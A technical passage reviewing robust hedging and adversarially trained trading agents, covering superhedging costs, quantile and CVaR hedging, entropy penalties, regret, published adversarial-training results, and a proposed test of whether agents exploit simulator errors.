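Scenarios can also come from a forecaster's past errors. *Plan Before You Trade* (Go, Deb and Banerjee, 2026) uses this approach in FinPILOT, a method that adjusts a trained trading agent just before each trade. A separate forecaster predicts prices for the next 50 days. FinPILOT creates alternative paths by adding random errors to the forecast, with sizes and correlations taken from the forecaster's errors in a validation year. It adjusts the agent's policy to do better on these paths, makes one day's trade and repeats the process the next day.

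FinPILOT plans under uncertainty, but it does not optimise for the worst case. It maximises the average result minus λ times the downside deviation, which measures how far results fall below that average. Go and colleagues set λ between 0.05 and 0.15. Suppose a trade earns 12 in half the scenarios and loses 8 in the other half. The average is 2 and the downside deviation is about 7.1. With λ at 0.1, the score is about 1.3, so the agent makes the trade. An agent that maximised its worst-case result would refuse the trade because it could lose 8.

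Go and colleagues tested FinPILOT on 28 large US stocks and 22 currency pairs, with five types of agent and three test years, 2023 to 2025. FinPILOT raised total return in 28 of the 30 combinations of market, agent and year, and the Sharpe ratio in 27. But on the stocks, the average maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) rose for all five types of agent. For one of them, return rose from 12.9% to 36.3% and drawdown from 11.5% to 14.2%. On currencies, drawdown fell for all five.

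Larger adjustments helped when the forecast was informative and hurt when it was weak, as on the stocks in 2024. An agent that optimises heavily on a poor forecast can therefore do worse than one that ignores it.

Used as the model set, FinPILOT's scenarios cover only forecast errors like those in the validation year. The random errors average zero, so if a forecast is consistently too optimistic, the scenarios are still centred on it. Go and colleagues also assume that the agent's trades do not affect prices, so the scenarios don't show how the market would respond to a large order. All the results come from historical data, not live trading.

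## What does worst-case protection cost, and can it be weakened?

In several standard market models, worst-case protection for a call costs as much as the share itself, because the cheapest strategy guaranteed to cover the call is to buy the share and hold it. For an agent with nothing to hedge, the equivalent is never to trade. Sellers can lower the price by accepting a weaker guarantee, but some weaker guarantees let a trained agent accumulate losses in the outcomes those guarantees don't cover.

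### When the cheapest superhedge is the whole share

A call never pays more than the share is worth, so a seller who buys one share and keeps it until expiry is always covered. For a one-year call with strike 100 on a stock at 100, this hedge costs 100. If volatility stays below 30%, 11.92 is enough. That amount rises with the ceiling on volatility, to 38.29 at 100%, 68.27 at 200% and 95.45 at 400%.

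Many models put no upper limit on volatility. Cvitanić, Pham and Touzi proved in 1999 that when volatility is random and unbounded, the superhedging price of a European claim equals the cost of the cheapest buy-and-hold position that covers it. *Buy-and-Hold Property for Fully Incomplete Markets when Super-replicating Markovian Claims* (2017) extends the result to a wider class of markets. This class includes the Heston model and models with rougher volatility paths, according to *Super-replication in Fully Incomplete Markets* (2015).

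This price applies even if the seller knows every parameter of the Heston model. A martingale measure has to remove the stock's expected gain, but it can push volatility up or down because volatility is not a traded asset. Some of these measures drive volatility to 400% almost at once and keep it there. The Heston model gives such paths a tiny but positive probability, so a superhedge has to cover them.

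*Measuring and hedging financial risks in dynamical world* gives the general rule that, under unbounded volatility, the seller must cover the payoff's concave envelope, the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the payoff. For a put with strike 100, the envelope is flat at 100, so the seller must set aside the full strike in cash. For the spread between calls with strikes 100 and 120, the envelope rises in a straight line to 20 at a share price of 120 and then stays flat. The seller buys one sixth of a share for 16.67, compared with a cost of at most 11.8 when volatility stays between 10% and 30%.

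Trading costs can have the same effect even when volatility is constant and known. A seller who adjusts a Black-Scholes hedge n times a year trades an amount roughly proportional to 1/√n each time, so total trading grows like √n. Moving from daily adjustments to one every minute of the trading day multiplies total trading by about 20. Adjusting less often saves money, but the price can then move any distance between trades. *There is no Nontrivial Hedging Portfolio for Option Pricing with Transaction Costs* (Soner, Shreve and Cvitanić, 1995) proves that buying the share is the cheapest way to cover a call with certainty in the Black-Scholes model when costs are proportional to the value traded, however small the costs are. *On the possibility of hedging options in the presence of transaction costs* (Levental and Skorohod, 1997) reaches the same conclusion for any stock whose price has some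 chance of fluctuating and some chance of staying stable. *Super-Replication with Fixed Transaction Costs* (2016) shows that a fixed fee per trade also leads to buy-and-hold for convex payoffs in a large class of models.

Transaction costs raise the superhedging price much less when trading dates are fixed and price moves are limited. In the market where the stock can go to 120, 110, 90 or 80, a charge of 1 per share bought raises the superhedging price of the call from 10 to 10.50. Unlimited price moves are a bigger problem for an agent than transaction costs. If a simulator adds normally distributed noise to the logarithm of the price, any positive price is possible at the next date, and the superhedging price of the call equals the price of one share, even if trading is free.

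A seller who follows such a hedge buys the share and ignores all the simulator's information about volatility and order flow. The training is then wasted, just as it is for a profit-seeking agent that never trades.

### Using the superhedge without charging its price

A seller can use the superhedge without charging its full price. Cox and Obłój (2008), in *Robust hedging of double touch barrier options*, studied a contract that pays 1 if the stock reaches both an upper and a lower barrier before expiry. Their price bounds use only the market prices of ordinary calls and puts, and Cox and Obłój consider the bounds too wide for quoting prices. But a seller can charge a model's fair price p and pay the higher price p̄ for the superhedge. The seller then breaks even on average before costs and can never lose more than p̄ − p.

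One of their hedges, with barriers at 117 and 83, can easily be checked by hand. The seller buys 0.05 puts with strike 103 and, if the stock falls to 83, agrees to buy 0.05 shares at that price on the expiry date. If the stock ends at S, below 103, the puts pay 0.05 × (103 − S) and the share agreement gains 0.05 × (S − 83), for a total of exactly 1. Above 103, the agreement alone is worth more than 1. If the stock never falls to 83, the seller owes nothing. A sudden jump below 83 helps the seller, who then agrees to a lower purchase price.

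Cox and Obłój compared their hedges with a daily delta-vega hedge on paths from a Heston model. Transaction costs were 0.5% for the stock and 1% for options. They scored each hedge by exponential utility. The table shows each score as the certain loss a trader would consider equally bad, in percent of the contract's payout.

| Barriers | Position in the contract | Delta-vega hedge | Robust hedge |
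|---|---|---|---|
| 130 and 70 | Sold | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 130 and 70 | Bought | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 117 and 83 | Sold | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| 117 and 83 | Bought | 13.0 | 7.5 |
| 103 and 97 | Sold | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 103 and 97 | Bought | 7.2 | 18.1 |

The seller's robust hedge did better than the delta-vega hedge for all nine pairs of barriers tested. The buyer's did better for seven and worse for the two narrowest, where the stock usually hits both barriers early and the delta-vega hedge needs little trading. Much of the advantage comes from avoiding trading costs. *Robust pricing and hedging of double no-touch options* (2009) describes a similar test of a contract that pays 1 if an exchange rate stays between two barriers. Trading costs averaged 0.32 for the delta-vega hedge and 0.13 for the robust one, on a contract with a fair price of only 0.35. The best robust hedge for a buyer of that contract was to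 do nothing.

The benchmark was not a strong one. It used the Black-Scholes formula to calculate positions in a market that followed the Heston model, and Cox and Obłój concede that a better dynamic hedge might reverse the ranking. Obłój and Ulmer (2012), in *Performance of Robust Hedges for Digital Double Barrier Options*, ran a broader comparison of robust hedges with delta and delta-vega hedging. Their markets were also simulated, with random volatility and jumps, and were fitted to the exchange rate between the Australian and US dollars. The robust hedges typically did substantially better when the trader was unsure of the model, faced trading costs, or both.

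*Empirical Analysis of the Model-Free Valuation Approach* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) later tested superhedging on real option quotes for seven large US stocks from 2018 to 2022. The claim pays the rise, if any, in a share's price over a 28-day window that begins on a future date. The superhedge combines the 20 most heavily traded calls with a stock position that changes once. The table gives each hedge's value at expiry minus the payoff, as a percentage of the initial share price.

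| Hedge | Average | Middle half of results | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Scholes | 0 | −2 to 5 | −147 |
| Local volatility | −1 | −3 to 3 | −147 |
| Heston | 2 | −2 to 5 | −132 |
| Superhedge | 5 | 1 to 6 | −3 |

The superhedge nearly eliminated disastrous losses. Its worst result should have been zero or better, but it fell short because the calculation requires the hedge to cover the claim only on a grid of prices. Chen and colleagues conclude that the superhedge is only marginally more conservative than the standard models. That seems to understate the difference, since its average surplus of 5% of the share price exceeds the claim's entire value in the Black-Scholes model at 30% volatility, which is about 3.3%. The spread of results does support their conclusion, since the middle half of the superhedge's outcomes covers no wider a range than that of the other hedges.

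In *Static Hedges for Reverse Barrier Options with Robustness Against Skew Risk*, Maruhn, Nalholm and Fengler used almost seven years of data on the German DAX index and also found that a robust hedge worked in practice. Their hedge protects against changes in how implied volatility varies with the strike. All these hedges rely on a liquid options market, so they are not available to an agent that can trade only the share.

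### Covering the claim most of the time

The seller can also pay less by giving up certainty. In the four-price market, ignoring 120 and 80 cuts the capital needed for the call from 10 to 5. The seller still holds half a share, and loses 5 if either ignored price occurs. Ignoring only 80 cuts the capital to 6.67.

Föllmer and Leukert (1999) turned this into a method in *Quantile Hedging*. The seller either picks a probability, such as 98%, and finds the least capital that covers the claim with at least that probability, or starts with a fixed sum and maximizes the probability of cover. When every claim has an exact hedge, the best outcomes to abandon are those that cost the most to cover relative to their probability. Suppose 120 and 80 each have a probability of 1%, and 110 and 90 each have 49%. The two extreme prices account for half of the superhedging price but only 2% of the probability,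 so a seller who accepts 98% needs only 5.

The criterion measures how often the hedge fails but not the size of the losses. Risk measures such as CVaR include the size, and Obłój and Wiesel extend their estimates of superhedging prices to this kind of standard. With capital of 5 and half a share, the seller loses 5 in two fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes and nothing in the rest of that 5%, so the average loss over them is 2. Adding 2 to the capital brings CVaR to zero, so the price under this standard is 7.

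Unlike superhedging, both methods need probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong and large moves happen 10% of the time, the seller who paid for 98% cover is covered only 90% of the time.

### Restricting the paths in advance

In *Conservative Delta Hedging* (Mykland, 2000), the seller uses a statistical forecast to calculate an interval that should contain some feature of the price path, such as its total variance over the year. The seller then superhedges on every path for which that feature falls inside the interval.

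To hedge a call, the seller can set a budget B for the stock's total variance and, at each moment, hold the Black-Scholes hedge for the part of B not yet used. If total variance stays within B until expiry, the portfolio is then worth at least the payoff. With a budget equivalent to 30% volatility for a year, the hedge costs 11.92, the same as with a 30% ceiling on volatility at every moment, but it covers more paths. For example, the stock could spend three weeks at 100% volatility if it averaged no more than about 18% for the rest of the year.

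If the stock exhausts the budget before expiry, the guarantee lapses, but the seller can anticipate this and decide whether to add money. With a quantile hedge, the seller has no such warning in the four-price example, because the stock moves only once and that move causes the loss. The interval is also fixed without regard to the claim, whereas a quantile hedge leaves unprotected the outcomes that are most expensive to cover for that claim.

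### Ruling out deals that are too good

The no-arbitrage condition allows some very strange prices. In the four-price market, a call priced just below 10 offers no arbitrage, yet a seller who holds half a share gains almost 5 after a small move and loses a tiny sum after a large one. Cochrane and Saá-Requejo (2000), in *Beyond Arbitrage*, assume that traders would quickly take any deal this good, so they add a limit on the Sharpe ratio to the no-arbitrage condition.

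Cochrane and Saá-Requejo apply the limit by dividing each outcome's probability under a martingale measure by its real probability. No trade priced by that measure can have a Sharpe ratio above the standard deviation of these ratios, so they keep only the measures for which the standard deviation is within the limit. If large moves have a real probability of 2% and the limit is 0.5 per period, a permitted measure can raise that probability to at most 9%. The highest price for the call is then 5.45. At that price, a seller who holds half a share gains 0.45 after a small move and loses 4.55 after a large one, which gives a Sharpe ratio of exactly 0.5.

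This narrows the range of plausible prices but does not produce a hedge that covers the claim. The range also depends on the assumed probability of 2%. If the real probability were 10%, the same seller would lose 0.05 on average.

### Penalties and regret

Excluding a model completely is a crude decision when the evidence against it is weak. A developer can instead keep every model in the set and subtract a penalty that grows as the model becomes less plausible. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty*, use relative entropy as the penalty. Write L for the loss and R(P) for the relative entropy of a model P measured from the simulator's law. The worst case is then

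max_P { E_P[L] − θR(P) } = θ log E[exp(L/θ)]

where θ sets the strength of the penalty and the expectation on the right is under the simulator's law. The right side is the entropic risk from deep hedging, with λ equal to 1/θ. A hedging agent with exponential utility therefore already trains against an adversary, one that pays for every distortion.

For the seller with capital of 5 and half a share, the penalised worst case is 1.37 when θ is 1, so the seller needs 6.37 in total to cover the call. Under the worst model, a large move has a 75% probability. As θ falls towards zero, the required capital approaches 10, and as θ grows, it approaches 5.10, the expected payoff. The seller gives up a fixed limit on the expected loss. Under a model P, the limit is the penalised worst case plus θR(P), so it rises gradually as reality departs from the simulator. Outcomes with zero probability in the simulator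 have an infinite penalty and get no protection.

The regret of a policy under a model is the gap between its expected result and that of the best policy for that model. Minimising the largest regret can keep an agent from refusing to trade, because it treats missed profits as seriously as losses. Suppose again that the chance of a rise lies between 0.45 and 0.65 and that the agent can buy or sell at most one share. Each share bought earns between −1 and 3 on average. Doing nothing has a regret of up to 3. Buying half a share minimises the largest regret, which is 1.5 at either end of the range, but the agent accepts an average loss of 0.50 in the worst case.

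An agent that minimises regret can trade more when a model is added to the set, which a worst-case agent never does. If the developer widens the range to include a 0.75 chance of a rise, the regret-minimising agent buys two thirds of a share. One badly optimistic simulator in an ensemble is therefore enough to make it trade.

### Where an agent can put its losses

A seller has usually agreed to a claim before choosing the hedge, which limits how much the seller can lose if the model ignores an outcome, whereas a trading agent chooses its own positions. Suppose the agent can sell a contract for 0.10 that pays the buyer 10 if the stock goes to 120 or 80, and nothing after a small move. The true probability of a large move is 2%, so the agent loses 0.10 on average per contract sold. In the simulator, the probability is only 0.02%. The table shows how many contracts the agent would sell if it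 maximised simulated profit subject to each hard requirement, or if it minimised the penalised loss.

| Standard | Contracts sold |
|---|---|
| No loss at any of the four prices | None |
| No loss at 110 or 90 | No limit |
| No loss with probability 95% | No limit |
| CVaR over the worst 5% no greater than zero | No limit |
| Relative-entropy penalty, θ = 1 | 0.39 |

If the extreme prices are ignored, the sale always makes a profit, so the agent sells as much as it can. The 95% standard fails in a more disturbing way, because the agent would meet it in the real market too, avoiding a loss 98% of the time however many contracts it sold. CVaR would stop the sale if the probability of a large move in the simulator were above 0.05%. Below that, every extra contract lowers the measured risk.

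The penalty limits the position because exponential utility weighs a loss of 100 far more than ten times as heavily as a loss of 10. But it still relies on the simulator giving large moves some probability. If that probability were zero, this agent would also sell without limit. With a Sharpe-ratio limit of 0.5, a developer could treat the profit from selling the contract as a sign that the simulator is wrong, because the trade has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.69 in the simulator. An agent could still collect false profits that stay below the limit.

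This is a calculation rather than an experiment with trained agents. The nearest test is by François and colleagues, who found that a looser CVaR standard led to more speculation, but they used a market model with no deliberately excluded outcomes.

The same weakness applies to the market's response to orders. If a developer drops the weakest price responses from the set because they look unlikely, an agent that pushes prices will rely on the stronger ones that remain.

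A developer can keep the cheaper standard for everyday results and also cap the loss across a much wider set of outcomes. With a cap of 20 across all four prices, the agent could sell at most two of the contracts, since each can lose 9.90. The barrier-option seller had the same kind of protection, an affordable hedge with a known maximum loss.

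## What happened when trading agents were trained against an adversary?

In most published tests, trading agents that trained against an adversary lost less in unfamiliar markets than agents that trained without one. In one simulated market with rising volatility, adversarial training cut the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes by 19%. The gains were much smaller in a stable market, and there were none for some stocks. These tests did not directly measure whether the agents had stopped profiting from their simulators' errors.

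### From random parameters to an adversary

Varying the simulator's parameters at random during training is a simple way to prepare a hedging agent for many models. Lütkebohmert, Schmidt and Sester published this method in *Robust Deep Hedging* (2022). *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) uses it as a benchmark. In that paper's version, the simulator draws new parameters at every step of every path from a range that spans past estimates.

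Random variation trains the agent for the average of the range, not for its worst point. Suppose a stock goes from 100 to 110 or 90, and the simulator draws the chance of a rise evenly between 0.45 and 0.65 on each path. The simulated stock then behaves like one with a fixed chance of 0.55. Buying a share earns 1 on average, so an agent that maximizes only expected profit buys up to its limit. The same agent trained against the worst chance in the range would not trade.

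In *Robust Hedging GANs* (2024), Limmer and Horvath used a generative network as the adversary and penalised it for departing from a reference distribution. The later hedging methods of He et al. and Schneider et al. need no second network, because they calculate the attack from the hedge's own losses.

### One round of training

Schneider and colleagues use an attack that changes both the simulated paths and their probabilities. We can follow one round by hand for a seller who trades only once. Suppose the seller received 5 for the call with strike 100, and the policy currently holds 0.7 shares. The simulator gives the stock a 0.6 chance of rising to 110 and a 0.4 chance of falling to 90.

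| | Stock rises | Stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated price | 110 | 90 |
| Simulated probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Seller's loss | −2 | 2 |
| Probability after the attack | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Price after the attack | 110.54 | 88.75 |
| Seller's loss after the attack | −1.84 | 2.87 |

The program first calculates the loss on each path. The seller gains 2 if the stock rises and loses 2 if it falls, so the average loss is −0.40, which is a profit.

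The program then shifts probability towards the costly path, up to a limit on relative entropy. With a limit of 0.05, the chance of a fall increases to about 0.56 and the average loss to 0.24.

Next, the adversary moves each price in the direction that raises the loss. After a rise, the seller holds too few shares and loses another 0.3 for each further increase of 1 in the price. After a fall, the seller holds too many and loses another 0.7 for each further decrease of 1. The adversary moves the price further after a fall because the loss is more sensitive to the price there. If the root-mean-square movement is 1, the average loss reaches 0.80.

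Finally, the program updates the policy to lower the average loss on the altered paths, treating the attack as fixed. Each extra share raises that loss by about 1.7, so the policy buys less. Ordinary training would make it buy more, because each extra share lowers the average loss on the original paths by 2. The next round starts with a new attack on the updated policy. After enough rounds, the holding settles near half a share, where the two losses are equal and the adversary gains nothing by shifting probability between them.

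The full method does the same for batches of up to 10,000 paths with a price on every trading date. When the program calculates how a price change would affect the loss, it includes the effect on the network's trades, since prices are among the network's inputs. In their tests on the Heston model, Schneider and colleagues begin with 300 passes of ordinary training, then give the original and altered paths equal weight.

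### Making the worst case computable

Finding the exact worst law in a Wasserstein ball means searching an infinite-dimensional set. Standard shortcuts require properties such as convexity, which the loss of a neural-network hedge does not have. He and colleagues therefore let the adversary move only the N training paths, each of which keeps its probability of 1/N. They measure the movement of a path by its largest price change on any date, and limit the average movement to a radius δ. When this average is a root mean square, a nearly optimal attack for small δ changes every price on path n by

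δ × gₙ / √(average of g² over all paths)

up or down, whichever raises the loss. Here gₙ measures how sensitive the loss is to the path. It is the sum, over all dates, of the absolute rate at which the loss changes with that date's price.

He and colleagues prove that the restriction barely weakens the adversary when δ is small. The restricted adversary can use the attack in the formula, and all its attacks stay inside the ball. The worst loss it can cause therefore lies between the loss from the formula and the worst loss in the whole ball. An earlier theorem shows that the gap between these two bounds becomes negligible relative to δ as δ shrinks.

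For larger radii, He and colleagues take 20 small steps of this kind and scale the movements back to the permitted radius. The more damaging of their two algorithms separately adjusts how far each path moves and in which direction.

### What a local attack can miss

This attack gives no superhedging guarantee, because it follows the slope of the loss near the simulated paths and can miss a larger loss further away. Suppose the seller holds no shares and owes a claim that pays nothing up to a stock price of 114, then rises linearly to 10 at 115. At simulated prices of 110 and 90, the slope of the loss is zero, so the attack leaves the prices unchanged, however many steps it takes. Yet moving 4% of the probability from 110 to 115 would stay within a Wasserstein ball of radius 1, measured by root-mean-square movement, and add 0.40 to the seller's expected loss.

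The loss the program finds is therefore at most the true worst-case loss and may be well below it, but a guarantee needs an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Schneider and colleagues prove that their combined attack is accurate when both of its limits are small. When the limits are larger, the loss it finds can also be well below the worst case.

Even an exact solution would limit only the chosen risk measure, whereas superhedging rules out a loss in any permitted outcome.

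### Attacks on an ordinary hedge

He et al. first attacked a normally trained hedging agent. The agent had sold a call in the Heston model and traded the stock and a variance swap to minimise CVaR. The table compares its CVaR under attack with that of an agent trained against attacks of radius 0.1. The two columns come from separate tests, so the comparison is approximate. The losses exclude the premium, which would lower every figure by the same amount.

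| Radius of the attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 4.58 | 3.12 |
| 0.5 | 8.07 | 4.32 |

An attack of radius 0.1 raised the ordinary hedge's loss by 27%. Attacks smaller than this changed the autocorrelation of the paths by less than 0.005 and barely changed their covariances. A developer who compared only these statistics could easily accept a simulator in which a hedge looks much safer than it is. Adversarial training roughly halved the loss under the largest attack and added about 3% to the loss when there was no attack.

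This comparison favours the robust agent, because the test uses the type of attack it trained on. So He and colleagues also tested hedges on a million new, unaltered paths from the Heston model. This time they varied the number of training paths and chose the radius by its performance on separate validation paths.

| Training paths | Chosen radius | CVaR, ordinary training | CVaR, adversarial training |
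|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 6.21 | 2.86 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 3.00 | 2.55 |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.11 |
| 50,000 | 0.03 | 1.977 | 1.971 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 1.950 | 1.947 |

Adversarial training cut the loss by more than half with 5,000 training paths, but changed it by only 0.2% with 100,000. In this test, it mainly kept the agent from fitting noise in a small sample. That helps when the paths come from limited historical data, but a developer with a simulator can usually generate more.

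The small-sample result is still relevant to exploitation because a fixed set of 5,000 paths is an inaccurate simulator of the Heston model, and an agent can learn to profit from chance patterns in those paths. He and colleagues report losses on new paths but not on the training paths, so we can't tell how much false profit each agent had found.

The best radius also varied widely, falling a hundredfold as the number of paths rose from 5,000 to 100,000. In the simpler Black-Scholes model, it was only 0.01 for 5,000 paths, and adversarial training hardly changed the loss (2.411 against 2.414). He and colleagues name this sensitivity as a limitation.

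He and colleagues also ran two harder tests. When they changed the Heston parameters by up to 10% after training, the results followed much the same pattern as before. When they added trading costs of 0.5%, the adversarial agents kept their advantage, and the losses were still falling at 100,000 paths. Adversarial training took about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Tests on recorded prices

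He and colleagues also used the recorded share prices of five large US companies to test hedges for an Asian put, which pays when the average price over the period is below the starting price. The agents trained on paths from a simple model in which drift and volatility depend on the price. One group used a single set of parameters estimated from the 250 days before 8 March 2020. The other used parameters drawn at random from ranges estimated from data since 2008, following the method of Lütkebohmert, Schmidt and Sester.

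The test used 300 windows of 30 days between March 2020 and September 2021, with each starting price scaled to 10. The table shows the entropic risk.

| Stock | Single parameters, ordinary | Single parameters, adversarial | Parameter ranges, ordinary | Parameter ranges, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.292 | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| Amazon | 0.297 | 0.241 | 0.301 | 0.315 |
| Berkshire Hathaway | 0.199 | 0.169 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
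| Alphabet | 0.261 | 0.240 | 0.380 | 0.397 |
| Microsoft | 0.327 | 0.189 | 0.269 | 0.278 |

Adversarial training around a single set of parameters gave the lowest risk for all five stocks. The improvement over ordinary training ranged from 8% for Alphabet to 42% for Microsoft. He and colleagues averaged the results of six adversarial agents with different settings rather than tuning the radius on these prices.

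For every stock, combining the two kinds of protection worked less well than using parameter ranges alone. He et al. suggest that ranges estimated from old data can train an agent for conditions that no longer hold. Training on a wider variety of models therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent safer in later market conditions.

The methods ranked differently in an earlier test in the same paper. On a single price path per stock, starting on 9 March 2020 as markets were crashing, the agents with parameter ranges beat the ordinary agents with single parameters for all five stocks. One path per stock is too little evidence to rank the methods. The 300 windows are better evidence, but they overlap heavily, since only about 13 separate windows fit in the period.

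### When the market keeps changing

Schneider and colleagues tested their combined attack in a Heston market that changed steadily over eight blocks of 4,000 paths. Between the first block and the last, the stock's annual drift rose from 0 to 20% and its long-run volatility from 20% to 40%. They trained the agents on the first five blocks, chose the attack's limits on the sixth, and used the seventh and eighth as the near and far future. The table shows CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes, averaged over five training runs.

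| Training method | Near future | Far future |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.95 | 8.99 |
| Changed probabilities only | 7.24 | 8.13 |
| Moved paths only | 7.05 | 7.81 |
| Both | 6.64 | 7.27 |
| Both, with more weight on recent paths | 6.60 | 7.22 |

The combined attack reduced far-future CVaR by 19.2%, more than either part did alone, while the average result worsened only slightly, from −4.53 to −4.57. Giving recent paths more weight helped every method, but only a little when both parts of the attack were used.

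Schneider and colleagues examined the altered paths and found that the attack had mostly increased the size of price swings and had changed the final price relatively little. Volatility also rose in the test market, which should favor an agent trained against larger swings. The experiment does not show how the agent would do if volatility fell.

The benefit almost disappeared when the market stayed the same. In a stable Heston market, adversarial training reduced CVaR by 2.4%, and all of that reduction came from moving the paths. An attack with several steps did no better than one with a single step (3.545 against 3.543). With trading costs of 0.5%, the reduction fell to 0.3%. In the changing market, the same costs cut the far-future gain to 6.6%, and moving the paths without changing their probabilities produced a worse hedge than ordinary training. Schneider and colleagues suggest that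 trading costs already discourage the erratic trades that adversarial training would otherwise remove.

For their remaining test, they fitted separate models to the same five companies' prices from 2008 to 2019 for training, 2020 to 2023 for choosing the attack's limits, and 2024 to 2025 for the final evaluation. As in the study by He and colleagues, they trained agents on single parameters and on varying parameters, which gave ten comparisons. The agents hedged an Asian call, which pays when the average price is above the strike.

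Training against the combined attack lowered entropic risk in six of ten comparisons with ordinary training, left it unchanged in three and raised it slightly in one. The largest improvement was for Alphabet with varying parameters, where risk fell from 0.339 to 0.302. In the three ties, validation had selected no attack, so the method reverted to ordinary training. The best agents trained against an attack in those three cases had slightly higher risk than ordinary agents. If those agents are counted instead, adversarial training lowered risk in six comparisons and raised it in four.

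Changing only the probabilities raised risk in all ten comparisons, and moving only the paths on their own raised it in nine. The combined attack reduced risk in six cases, but average profit was lower in all six. Volatility was lower in the test years than in the validation years for all five stocks, so extra caution helped less in this test than in the rising-volatility experiment.

The final prices in this test came from fitted models rather than directly from the market. Schneider and colleagues also counted any loss larger than 1, a tenth of the starting price, as a loss of 1. As a result, we can learn little from the scores about the severe losses that superhedging is meant to prevent.

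### An adversary inside a learned simulator

The hedging studies used models with explicit formulas. In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train a profit-seeking agent in a learned simulator. The simulator is a generative adversarial network that produces market data from recent prices, random noise and 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates.

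The adversary is a second reinforcement-learning agent that changes the economic indicators to make the trading agent earn less. The trading agent can't see these changes, so it uses a separate network to estimate the market's current state from recent data. Training two agents together can be unstable because each keeps adapting to the other, so Xia and colleagues train each agent against an average of its opponent's past policies.

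Once a day, the trading agent chooses whether to buy a single exchange-traded fund, sell it short or hold no position. Xia and colleagues tested it on nine funds that track commodities, currencies or stock indices, using recorded prices from 2021 to 2024. The table gives averages over the nine funds.

| Agent | Annual return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 16.5% | 17.8% |
| Random changes to the indicators, no adversary | 12.0% | 23.3% |
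| Adversary, but no learned simulator | 8.9% | 20.6% |
| Standard deep Q-learning | 9.7% | 25.5% |
| Buy and hold | −0.2% | 35.7% |

The comparison with random changes is the most informative because both agents trained in the same kind of simulator. The adversary improved the return and the drawdown on all nine funds. For FXB, which tracks the British pound, the agent without an adversary has the same figures as an unrelated baseline on all three reported measures. This suggests a copying error, but the improvement also holds for the other eight funds.

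In the version without the learned simulator, the adversary wasn't tied to a model of the market and altered the trading agent's observations directly. The agent often became too cautious. On a gold fund, it returned 1.4% a year with a drawdown of 2.8%, while the full method returned 9.0% a year with a drawdown of 8.3%.

Xia and colleagues also ran a statistical test on whether the full method earned higher returns than the version without an adversary across the nine funds. If the adversary made no real difference, a result at least this favourable would have a probability of about 0.002, the smallest value the test can produce with nine pairs. However, the test assumes the funds are independent, and three of them track US stock indices that tend to move together. Xia and colleagues report only one figure for each fund and method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

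Their adversary can exploit only what the simulator has learned about the economy. If the simulator is wrong about how gold responds to interest rates, every adversarial scenario contains the same mistake. Xia and colleagues say their method ensures that real returns stay above a worst-case level. That would require the real market to be among the scenarios the adversary can create, and the adversary to find the worst of them, but the paper doesn't establish either condition.

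### A simulator made of imitation traders

Another approach makes the training market react to the agent without adding an adversary. *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents* (Zhang and Yu, AAAI 2026) describes a simulator with ten artificial traders. Each trader learned to imitate ideal trades from a different period in the history of QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. A separate network combines their actions with the agent's own into a price change, so the agent's trades can affect the simulated price.

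Zhang and Yu tested the trained agent on 12 other stretches of QQQ data. The reinforcement-learning baseline trained on fixed historical prices, and the imitation baseline copied the ideal trades from the same data.

| Strategy | Average return | Average maximum drawdown | Return in rising markets | Return in falling markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent from the reactive simulator | 1.98% | 4.97% | 12.24% | −6.63% |
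| Reinforcement-learning baseline | 0.97% | 9.11% | 18.64% | −14.19% |
| Imitation baseline | −0.64% | 2.98% | 0.91% | −1.25% |
| Buy and hold | 0.96% | 9.11% | 18.64% | −14.19% |

The agent lost less than half as much as buy and hold in falling markets and kept about two-thirds of the gain in rising ones. Much of this protection may come from holding fewer shares. A portfolio of half QQQ and half cash would have returned about 0.5% on average, with a drawdown of roughly 4.6%. The agent earned about 1.5 percentage points more, but with only 12 tests the difference could be due to chance. The reinforcement-learning baseline was weak, since its results were almost identical to those of buy and hold.

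Zhang and Yu attribute the agent's caution to the simulator's reaction to trades, but they did not test whether that reaction was realistic. The price-setting network learned from historical data, in which the imitation traders' actions had no effect on the market, so it could learn how well those actions predicted price changes but not how far an order moves the price. If buying usually came before a rise in the data, an agent might learn to raise the simulated price just by buying. The final tests used recorded prices, so they couldn't show whether the agent had learned to do this.

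### A direct test of exploitation

All four studies judged trained agents mainly by their results on new paths, in changed markets or on recorded prices. A good result could mean that the agent had stopped exploiting its simulator, that it took smaller positions, or that it happened to be prepared for the change that followed. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to measure each agent's profit both in its simulator and in the market the simulator imitates.

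A researcher could do this without risking money by replacing the real market with an artificial one, which should have known rules and react to orders. The researcher would record trading in the artificial market, fit a learned simulator to those records, and train several agents in the simulator, some normally, some with random changes to the simulator, and some against an adversary. At regular intervals, each agent would trade in both the simulator and the artificial market, without learning from the artificial market.

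With J for the expected result in the stand-in market and J′ for the expected result in the simulator, the key measurement is

[J′(π) − J′(π₀)] − [J(π) − J(π₀)]

where π₀ is the policy before training in the simulator and π is the policy afterwards. This is the part of the improvement that did not carry over. Subtracting the initial results removes any error that affects both policies equally. Ariq and Ahmad's robot experiment, which followed policies through further training in a learned simulator, took similar measurements but did not include an adversary.

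The agent in the earlier example holds 100 shares and can pay 30 to push up their price with a large order. The order earns 70 in the simulator, where the price rises by 1, but loses 10 in the stand-in market, where it rises by only 0.2. If the agent begins by doing nothing and learns to place the order, the measurement is 80. If it trained against every price rise from 0 to 1, it would not place the order, and the measurement would be zero. If the range were only 0.5 to 1, it would still place the order, and the measurement would be 80.

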